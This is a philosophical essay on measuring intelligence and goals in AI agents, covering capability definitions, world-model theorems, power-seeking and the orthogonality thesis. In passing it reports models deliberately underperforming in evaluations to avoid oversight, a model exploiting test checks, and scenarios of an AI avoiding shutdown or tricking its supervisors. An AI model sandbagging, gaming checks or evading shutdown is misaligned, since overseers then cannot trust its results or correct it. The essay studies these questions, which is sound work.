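The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it also holds back on these, the prediction is too low and the model looks more committed than it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites research suggesting that some models deliberately underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. The method also assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always understood this, although on three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

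Everitt and colleagues scored models only on the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model with those aims has a reason to stop measuring early. An evaluator could mistake its success at those aims for slacking. The researchers ran the experiments in March and April 2025 and couldn't systematically evaluate models trained to reason at length, because those models often invented the environment's replies. The results are therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is in current models.

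This method does not work for a machine with a fixed goal. If the sand counter handles blocks at random in both the small tasks and the large one, the predicted result equals the random result, and the formula divides zero by zero.

### Able if it tried

People ordinarily accept that someone can have an ability without using it. A pianist who refuses to play at a party can still play the piano. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this idea to trained networks. Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try".

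The full version refers to *background conditions*, which include the prompt and the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

Harding and Sharadin include the clause about explanation because reliable success can be a coincidence. A person might sort genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels, but he couldn't judge a new one. They cite the real case of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, its performance dropped.

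Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. If it is, its output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" The evaluator can replace 23 with 24, and can separately ask for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that is adding will change its answer to the first and repeat 57 for the second. A model that answers 57 because the prompt told it to answer 57 to everything will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24.

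To assess a capability, the evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail the test for trying. The evaluator then checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. A fair comparison of two models may therefore need different prompts, because the same prompt may bring out one model's ability and hinder the other's.

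This procedure, applied to METR's test, resembles the rule that discards cheating. Whether an exploit counts as trying depends on how the evaluator describes the capability. Sol's exploits were attempts to get past the checks, not to write a program that solves the problem. An evaluator could test for this by changing the problem while leaving the old answer in the hidden file. A model that copied its answer would still submit the old one, while the answer of a model that worked it out would change with the problem.

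Discarding outputs can also leave too little data, as METR found. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence becomes less reliable as the model tries to answer fewer questions well.

### What trying means for a network

This kind of trying requires no desire, effort or awareness. A short program that finds two numbers in a sentence and adds them would meet the condition. Harding and Sharadin accept this and don't mind whether the condition is called "trying". Such an undemanding definition makes it easier to decide what a machine can do, because nobody has to settle whether the network wants anything.

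The behavioural test works poorly for models that try but make mistakes. Suppose a model tries every sum but gets 40 percent wrong, and rarely repeats a wrong answer when the question is reworded. The test counts these inconsistent answers as failures to try. The remaining answers are almost all correct, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model adds nearly perfectly.

An evaluator could avoid this by looking at the whole pattern of answers, including how close the wrong ones are to correct, but would then have to decide how many mistakes a model could make while trying. That decision again requires an assumption about the model's competence.

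Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition. They acknowledge that behaviour can't distinguish two aims that would produce the same outputs in all conditions, and suggest examining what the network computes internally. For example, finding that a model carries digits from one column to the next would be evidence that it is adding, even if it often gets the final step wrong.

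### Revealing an ability or creating one

Harding and Sharadin distinguish two ways that changing the prompt can turn failure into success. *Few-shot prompting*, which places several solved examples before the question, can lead a model to attempt the intended task instead of another. *Chain-of-thought prompting*, which has the model reason in steps, makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. In the formula at the start of this section, the examples raise t and the reasoning raises s.

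Neither method alters the weights, so on this analysis both reveal a capability that the model already had. That is convincing when the only instruction is "think step by step", but less so when the prompt explains the rules of a game that is new to the model. The analysis implies that the model could play the game all along, because it succeeds when it tries under conditions that exist. It seems more accurate to credit the model with the ability to learn the game from an explanation, which is closer to what Chollet set out to measure.

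*Fine-tuning*, or further training of an existing model, changes the model's weights. Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model, so its success does not directly count as the old model's. They do count it as indirect evidence of the old model's ability if the extra training took very little computing, and suggest that the amount needed could indicate how hard the ability was to bring out.

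They argue that training on people's ratings of a model's answers mostly changes what the model tries to do. This training changes the weights relatively little, further training can easily undo it, and some prompts get around it. A model that has learned to refuse a request may therefore still be able to fulfil it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests another way to draw the line, by how likely a model is to solve a task within a limited amount of computing. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt before training has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90 percent has arguably sharpened an ability it already had. If the original chance was one in a billion, it is more natural to conclude that training created the ability.

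The evaluator has to decide what counts as having an ability, and a nonzero chance of success isn't enough. A program that picks every word at random could in principle write a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability. When a model rarely succeeds, its score also doesn't show whether it often tried and failed or seldom tried.

Fine-tuning could in theory work so well that a model never attempted a certain task under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest an amendment requiring some course of action to be practically available to the model, meaning that it has a reasonable chance of taking it.

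Under the amendment, the sand counter can't play chess, because it has no practical chance of making a move when asked, even if its planning would make it a formidable player. Without the amendment, an evaluator can't tell whether the machine would succeed, because there are no attempts to examine. To credit it with the ability, the evaluator would have to find the relevant planning inside it or give it a different goal, as the engineer did with the planner in the eight-state world.

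## Is there a part of intelligence that serves every goal?

The sand counter's knowledge of the world and planning methods might still help if an engineer gave it a new goal, such as winning at chess. If some part of intelligence serves every goal, an evaluator could measure that part without knowing the machine's goal.

Prediction is the obvious candidate. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an evaluator can score predictions objectively, but can't score steering without knowing the intended outcome. In their example, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If both get pineapple, Bob has steered well and Alice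 badly. But if both had predicted which pizza would arrive, anyone could check their predictions by opening the box.

### Scoring a prediction

A good scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky will be blue with probability 0.8 and grey with probability 0.2. If her score is simply the probability she gave to what happened, honesty earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68 on average. Claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.8, so she does better by exaggerating. A logarithmic rule removes this incentive:

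score = log₂(probability given to what happened)

The best possible score is now zero. Reporting honestly averages −0.72, claiming 90 percent averages −0.79, and claiming certainty risks a score of minus infinity. Other rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that only the logarithmic rule gives the same total whether the forecaster treats the sky's colour and the ground's wetness as one question or two. Developers use this rule to train language models to predict text.

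Steering has no such rule. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which roughly implies that any agent that pursues outcomes efficiently acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Observation can reveal errors in the probabilities but not in the utility function. Two minds with the same starting information therefore tend to make the same predictions as they improve, but they can still pursue different goals, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides.

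### Choosing what to predict

A machine's score under the logarithmic rule depends on which questions someone chooses to ask. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions about tides and 100 about computer chips, and a machine has time to study only half of them. It learns to give the right answer a probability of 90 percent on the questions it studies and 50 percent on the rest. The sand counter studies tides, and a machine that computes digits of pi studies chips. Both score about −115 on the whole test, but on the tide questions alone, the sand counter scores −15 and the other machine −100.

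Even if an evaluator tries to avoid the choice by scoring each machine on how well it predicts what it observes next, those observations depend on the machine's goal, which affects where it goes and what it looks at. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that predictions converge applies only to minds that start with the same information, and two machines with different goals will rarely have the same information for long. Memory and computing time are also limited. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that different models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

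Yudkowsky and Soares accept that predicting well requires steering. A physicist who wants to predict the world better may have to design an experiment, then change the plan after discovering halfway through that it needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a form of steering. They use this to argue that nobody can safely build a superintelligence that only predicts. It also means that a high prediction score partly reflects skill at steering.

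Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but can't drive the car, so something can predict well without steering what it predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples also show one ability at a time, since the stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers towards checkmate. But an economist still has to decide which data to collect, which is a form of steering, so the objection doesn't show that predictions can be made without any steering.

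### What a general agent must know

An evaluator could ask what an agent must know to achieve many different goals, instead of choosing a list of questions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals has a *world model*, meaning that its policy contains an approximation of how its environment works.

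The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. In each state the agent chooses an action, and fixed *transition probabilities* determine the next state. The world model has to approximate these probabilities.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

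The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 40 percent of the time. Failing at a goal that is nearly impossible for every agent therefore doesn't count against it.

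### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for recovering each transition probability from what the agent does. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often pulling a certain lever opens a hatch:

1. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can press a red button and then have the hatch open at most k times in ten pulls, or press a green button and then have it open more than k times.
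2. Record only which button the agent presses first.
3. Repeat with k rising from 0 to 10, and note when the agent switches from green to red.
4. Divide the value of k at the switch by the number of pulls.

If the hatch opens 30 percent of the time, the chance of more than two openings is 62 percent and the chance of more than three is 35 percent. The best possible agent therefore presses green when k is 2 or less and red when k is 3 or more, which gives an estimate of 3/10. Any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would make the agent switch at the same point. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to about 0.296 to 0.306.

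A less competent agent blurs the result. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose either button when k is 2 or 3, because the worse option is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. In general, if p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that:

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten pulls require a goal of depth 21, because the agent must return to the lever each time. With p at 0.3 and δ at 0.2, the maximum error is 0.16 at that depth and 0.016 at depth 2,001. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate must reveal the probability to within 0.05 at depth 2,001. But the agent may still know little about rare events. With δ at 0.2 and a depth of 2,001, if the hatch opens once in 1,000 pulls, the maximum error is slightly larger than the probability.

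The procedure works for any policy that meets the conditions, including an enormous table of prepared responses. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The goals in the proof are unusual because each is close to a bet on a probability, which the agent places by choosing its first button. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) call these goals unnatural and argue that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, provided the failure rate is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose its button by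 tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing about the probabilities.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between having the hatch open several times in a row and having it stay shut several times in a row. But he points out that after the first choice, an agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time to get back to the lever. A penalty for delay might make the theorem false. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that comparing long-term chances requires knowledge, but weaker evidence about what an agent needs to finish ordinary tasks on time.

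### One goal, or one step

The theorem doesn't apply to the sand counter, because the evaluator has to give the agent different goals and watch its choices change. The sand counter would count sand whatever goal it was given. It might have an exact estimate of how often the hatch opens, but these tests couldn't reveal it.

Even an agent that accepts every goal may need no world model if each goal ends after one action. To open the hatch on the next move, it only has to know which of two levers is more likely to work. It would choose the same lever whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.3 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing the policy of such a short-sighted agent doesn't usefully narrow down any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect.

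Harwood and colleagues calculated how much the policy of an agent with one goal contains. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, then learning which policy maximises a given reward function provides exactly this much information about the environment:

information in bits = number of states × log₂(number of actions)

With eight states and four actions, there are 4^8 possible policies. Each is the best in an equal share of environments, so knowing the best one provides 16 bits of information. A full description of the environment would need 224 separate probabilities. The amount is 16 bits for every reward function that doesn't value all states equally, but the content differs. A policy for reaching state 1 contains the best actions for getting there, but may contain nothing about how to reach state 5. A programmer could also write the policy's eight instructions by hand, so having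 this information doesn't show that the machine can learn.

An agent with one goal may need to know more if its surroundings keep changing. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains a theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt that if an agent can control one valued quantity despite many kinds of disturbance, it must have learned the causes of that quantity, the causes of those causes, and so on. A sand counter that coped with storms, thefts and broken sieves would therefore know a great deal. But the theorem only requires the counter to know what affects the count, so its goal would still determine which part of the world it had to understand.

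### Knowledge in pieces

Real agents are usually good at some goals and very bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that responds only to the current state and its goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. Similarly, an agent that loses 1 percent of the best possible chance of success at each step keeps about 37 percent of that chance after 100 steps and less than 1 percent after 500. For such agents, longer goals alone aren't enough for Richens and colleagues' formula to guarantee unlimited accuracy.

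Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. An online shopping agent may need to understand how to log in, but it can succeed with a completely wrong idea of what the other buttons do. They construct goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition, and prove that an agent with a low failure rate on those goals must have an accurate estimate of that transition's probability. This requirement is more realistic than competence at everything. However, their algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge but can't discover an unknown fact about the environment.

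Experiments suggest that agents often contain more information about their environment than the theorems guarantee. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorems gave no useful limit on the error, yet a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

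*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated robot arm trained on only four target positions. Researchers extracted a world model from the trained agent and used it to train a new policy, which performed almost optimally on all three test tasks. Larger networks tended to earn more reward and contain more accurate models. These results are evidence that some knowledge carries over between goals, although all the goals involved the same arm. Network size could also have improved both reward and accuracy without either causing the other.

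### Search

Knowledge alone doesn't make an agent capable. A beginner who has learned the rules of chess knows how every move changes the board, but still loses to Kasparov, who is much better at finding good moves. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers what a policy contains, not how an agent finds one, so it applies equally to a fast planner and a slow one that reaches the same decisions.

Some of this skill also carries over between goals. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that there may be objectively good steering strategies, since an instructor can teach a student to drive without knowing where the student will want to go. The planner in the eight-state world is a simple example, because it can use the same map and search after an engineer changes its target.

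Search methods also contain shortcuts that suit particular goals. A chess player trying to keep both queens on the board as long as possible could still look several moves ahead, but a strong player's sense of which positions are promising would often mislead them. An evaluator can measure how well a search method works over a range of goals, but the "no free lunch" results mean someone has to choose the range.

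### Power as a property of a position

Money and freedom of movement also help with many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions. For a state s, their formula is:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over reward functions R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can achieve from state s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

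Turner and colleagues compare three states in a small world. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others.

| State | What the agent can do there | Power when γ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Only stay | 0.50 |
| Return trip | Stay, or visit a neighbour that always sends it back | 0.59 |
| Open door | Stay, or move to a neighbour and remain there | 0.67 |

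The dead end offers one random reward, which averages 1/2. From the open door, the agent can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. The return trip falls in between because the agent can collect a better neighbour's reward only every other step.

These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward is in the dead end, an agent there has a power of 1, while agents in the other two states have none because they can't reach it. Turner and colleagues reduce this dependence by swapping which states receive which rewards. Suppose exactly one state has a reward, and it is the dead end, the open door or the open door's neighbour. The dead end has more power in the first case and the open door in the other two. They prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has more power in at least as many swaps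 as the second, whatever distribution the evaluator starts with. But this comparison counts every swap equally, and they acknowledge that some reward functions may be likelier than others in practice.

Power averages over goals, as universal intelligence does, but it doesn't measure the agent's skill. The formula uses the best possible policy for each reward function, so an excellent planner and a machine that acts at random have the same power in the same state. By this measure, even an unintelligent person gains power by learning a bank password.

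The sand counter could use boats and a large bank balance for almost any new goal, but losing them would not make it less intelligent. Erasing its knowledge of the world or its method of planning would damage the machine itself, so these are better candidates for a part of intelligence that serves many goals. An evaluator could test knowledge with a fixed list of things to predict, and planning with problems that include a complete map. The evaluator would still have to choose what to include in each test, and a machine that ignored the questions would score badly on both.

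## Does the orthogonality thesis need a goal-neutral notion of intelligence?

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". The thesis seems to require a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on any choice of goals.

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that either can change without changing the other. The thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence.

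Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out how to get what one wants. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational agent, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

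Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complex motivations, or enough processing power to connect them to its decisions. An intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), an online essay, argues that such exceptions exclude innumerable goals, either because an agent can't comprehend them or because they undermine themselves. A machine with n bits of memory to describe its goal can choose between at most 2^(n+1) − 1 descriptions, which is 2,047 if n is 10. The number of possible goals is unlimited, so every finite machine lacks the memory for nearly all of them. "More or less any final goal" therefore has to mean something like any goal that the machine has room to describe, which still includes counting sand but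 isn't a large share of all goals.

### What "the same level" means

The thesis has a simple logical form:

for every level L and every final goal G, there could be an agent with intelligence L and goal G

The level of intelligence, L, has to mean the same thing whichever goal it is paired with. Otherwise, nobody could say that a machine that counts grains of sand and one that computes digits of pi are equally intelligent, and the intelligence axis of Bostrom's graph would have no scale. Each family of definitions offers a possible scale.

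If intelligence is measured in bits of optimization power, the orthogonality thesis is false for goals that are easy to satisfy, because the goal limits the score. For example, an agent that only wants a fair coin not to land heads cannot score 20 bits by Yudkowsky's original formula. Bostrom's exceptions to the thesis don't cover this case, since the goal is simple and has nothing to do with the agent's intelligence.

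Dividing each agent's score by its maximum would let every agent reach 100 percent, but this would be harder for some goals than for others. In the eight-state world, a random agent scores 100 percent half the time if its goal is to reach any of states 1 to 4, but only one time in eight if its goal is to reach state 1. Even when two goals have the same maximum, one may be much harder to achieve than the other, as Legg pointed out. Bits can therefore provide an axis for the graph, but two agents with the same number of bits may differ greatly in the skill that Bostrom had in mind.

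The orthogonality thesis has different exceptions when intelligence means universal intelligence. On a symmetric reference machine, any agent that ignores rewards scores 0, so an agent that counts sand regardless of reward cannot score high. An agent that seeks rewards as a means to counting sand can score high, but its score depends on its expectations as well as its goal and planning ability.

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, uses AIXI to support the orthogonality thesis. He suggests pairing any measurable goal, such as counting sand, with a reward signal, which AIXI would then maximise about as well as any agent could. But AIXI's final goal would still be the reward, so if it found a way to get the reward without counting any sand, it would stop counting.

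Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article by Yudkowsky and others, acknowledges this limitation. AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power, can care only about functions of its sensory data, and adapting it to care about making diamonds would not be easy. The article treats this as a fact about one design, since the thesis requires only that some design exists for each goal. This defence is reasonable, but the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale is still a poor example of an agent that can have any goal.

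If intelligence means skill-acquisition efficiency, the question is whether a machine's final goal limits what it learns. A commenter on Millidge's blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) imagined two extremely advanced agents with equal computing power but different goals, and expected one to know more about metallurgy and the other more about prime numbers.

Chollet's formula partly corrects for such differences. Suppose both agents learn a metalworking task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The metallurgist already has 400 of those bits and needs 600 more, while the mathematician needs all 1,000. If neither forgets anything, priors plus experience add up to 1 for both agents (0.4 + 0.6 for the metallurgist and 0 + 1 for the mathematician). If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the weight times the threshold is 1, both score 0.5, although the metallurgist needs less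 practice. In reality, the metallurgist's head start might also reduce the generalisation difficulty, which would lower its score.

The formula doesn't correct for an agent that has no wish to practise. Arbital replies to a version of this worry, that a machine which only wants paperclips would neglect electromagnetism because it lacks curiosity. It argues that if studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, a capable machine would study it for that reason. This is convincing for open-ended goals, but a machine that only cares about one coin toss has much less reason to study anything. Its goal could limit how much it learns without limiting how fast it could learn.

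### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong avoids comparing most levels of intelligence. He argues that any agent can be made less intelligent, so only high levels of intelligence are in dispute. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal has feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or that the agent would need twenty years to check. He allows impossible goals. For example, an agent could try to disprove a basic rule of classical logic by looking for a contradiction in logic itself.

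"Highly intelligent" still needs a definition, and Armstrong uses two standards. He treats intelligence as efficiency, or how well an agent achieves its own goals in varied situations. But he defines a human-level AI as one that can do any task at least as well as an average human, including composing ironic limericks. The sand counter could do very well by the first standard and still refuse to write a limerick. It would meet both standards only if "can" means that it would succeed if it tried, as in Harding and Sharadin's account of capabilities.

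Armstrong's main argument needs only the first standard. Anyone who denies the thesis has to name a goal G that no efficient agent in the real world could have. Even a being with unlimited intelligence and resources that wanted G would then be unable to design such an agent, and so would a human society that spent a million years trying. Armstrong counts a society as a kind of agent, so a highly motivated society with plenty of resources would be unable to achieve G either. He considers these claims extraordinarily strong, and they are hard to believe about a goal like counting sand, which a motivated society could organise. The argument compares attempts at the same goal, so it doesn't require deciding whether counting sand is harder than computing pi.

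Armstrong is more cautious about agents that people could build, and says his arguments make the thesis more likely without proving it. One of his designs is an AI with two parts. The first measures progress towards G and erases the second if there isn't enough. The second part's only goal is to survive, so it works towards G. This resembles the compliant agent in the eight-state world, with the evaluator built into the machine. The design works only if the second part can't fool or disable the first. Armstrong recognises a similar limit when he imagines a committee of human-level AIs supervising a superintelligence. The arrangement fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee.

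Another of his arguments uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what would happen after each possible action and choose the best one. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G. But if the oracle only predicts the results of plans, the human-level AI has to think of the plans itself. A plan with 40 yes-or-no decisions has about a trillion versions, too many to ask about one at a time. For the combined system to be superintelligent, the oracle would also need to find good plans for whatever goal the other AI gave it. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who already accepts that planning can serve any goal.

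### Comparing agents goal by goal

Arbital's article gives a *strong form* of the thesis, which is that an intelligent agent with a given goal need be no harder to create than the goal is to pursue. It explains this by imagining aliens who offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty in working out how to make a lot of paperclips. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well:

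for every goal G, there could be an agent that wants G and achieves it at least as well as a mind that someone pays to achieve it

The compliant agent in the eight-state world is like a paid worker, because it heads for state 5 only when the evaluator makes it worthwhile. The strong form of the thesis implies that some agent could want state 5 for its own sake and reach it at least as often. The planner with a complete map becomes such an agent once an engineer stores 5 as its target.

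Some goals are hard for everyone, such as Arbital's example of making a certain code, computed from the exact physical state of the universe, equal zero as often as possible. Paying people wouldn't help them do this, so the strong form of the thesis doesn't imply that an agent could do it well. The Arbital article also excludes from the thesis goals that specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

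The strong form could still be false, so the article doesn't make the thesis true by definition. Suppose an agent could want paperclips for their own sake only if it had a mental defect that kept it from noticing how pointless they are. An agent paid to make paperclips wouldn't need the defect and might plan better. The article says that any special difficulty in continuing to want paperclips would also count against the thesis.

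Goal-by-goal comparison is enough to support the claim that a superb planner could have a strange goal. It isn't enough to put agents with different goals on one scale. An evaluator could try to build a scale by using paid minds as yardsticks. Suppose three such minds would achieve the following results if someone paid them for each task:

| Paid mind | Sand counted | Digits of pi computed on time |
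|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 10% |
| Expert | 60% | 50% |
| Specialist | 90% | 5% |

If the sand counter counts 60 percent of the sand and another machine computes 50 percent of the digits of pi, each does as well at its own goal as the expert would, so the evaluator could put both at the expert's level. But if the sand counter improves to 90 percent, it matches the specialist, who is better than the expert at counting sand and worse at computing pi. Neither the specialist nor the expert clearly ranks above the other, so the evaluator can no longer say which machine is more intelligent. Matching the expert at counting sand also wouldn't show that the sand counter could compute pi.

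A common scale reappears in the comments on Arbital's article, where Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, in which the efficiency approaches 100 percent as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99 percent confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the thesis required only 50 percent efficiency. He thought it might fail, for example, because systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence could have a fundamental advantage.

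Both standards compare agents with different final goals. Looking at technology partly solves the problem of comparing them, because agents with many different goals would want energy, materials and scientific knowledge as means. An evaluator could compare how well agents obtain these things without choosing a final goal for them. But the evaluator would still be averaging over a list of instrumental goals, and an agent with no use for technology would score badly.

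### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The meaning of intelligence also matters because people use the thesis in a larger argument about danger from AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, which could include extinction.

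Müller and Cannon call the opening premise the *singularity claim*. They accept both premises, but argue that each requires a different meaning of "intelligence".

Müller and Cannon argue that the singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, meaning something like human intelligence, but more of it. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The orthogonality thesis, they argue, is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning it. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow. Müller and Cannon add that treating instrumental intelligence as a part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part.

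Müller and Cannon then use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises, and on this reading they doubt the orthogonality thesis. Humans can reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, and act on the result. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see that as a mistake. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that greatly exceeds human abilities should be unable to reflect on its goals and revise them too.

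Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. Programs already play Go better than any person, but they have no information about anything outside the game and pose no existential risk. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon call this moving between *frames*. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which problem matters and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine with the general's ability could also reflect on its goals.

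Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The argument for existential risk assumes that the program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent, but could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary, and conclude that no notion of intelligence is both broad enough to make AI an existential risk and narrow enough to exclude ethical reflection.

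### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

Müller and Cannon's idea of general intelligence combines the ability to use many kinds of means with the ability to revise one's final goals. The sand counter has only the first. Even the general in their example chooses which battles to fight in order to win the war, and doesn't need to question whether to win it. If broad skill with means is enough to put an AI beyond human control, "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises. Bostrom's description fits that meaning, because he refers to prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning "in general".

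Their remaining question is why a mind with such broad abilities would stop short of revising its final goal. One answer is that it could consider a revision and find no reason to make it. Arbital gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He understands what the pill would do and refuses it because he doesn't want anyone to die. Similarly, suppose the sand counter expects to count a billion grains if it keeps its goal and a million if it adopts a kinder one. It compares the two futures using its present goal, so it keeps that goal.

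On this answer, no thought has to be inaccessible. The sand counter could understand that people value many things more than sand, and predict exactly how they would defend those values, while treating all of this as information about people. Some of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon consider inaccessible could even help an instrumental reasoner. One is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, since an agent with circular preferences can waste resources. Another is that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to make deals with it.

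Bostrom lists other circumstances in which an agent might change its final goals. Other agents may have preferences about its goals, or it may want to become the kind of agent that has certain values. It might also discard part of a complicated goal if storing that part uses more resources than the part is likely to be worth. In each case, the agent's existing goals give it a reason to change. These cases show that a final goal can change, but not that reflection leads every intelligent agent towards ethics.

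Müller and Cannon can reply that people revise their goals through ethical reflection, and that this is evidence about general intelligence. It is evidence that some intelligent agents can do so, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that other intelligent agents could exist that don't. People may also differ from the sand counter in having vague or conflicting goals, which give them something to work out when they reflect. Bostrom suggests that humans often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

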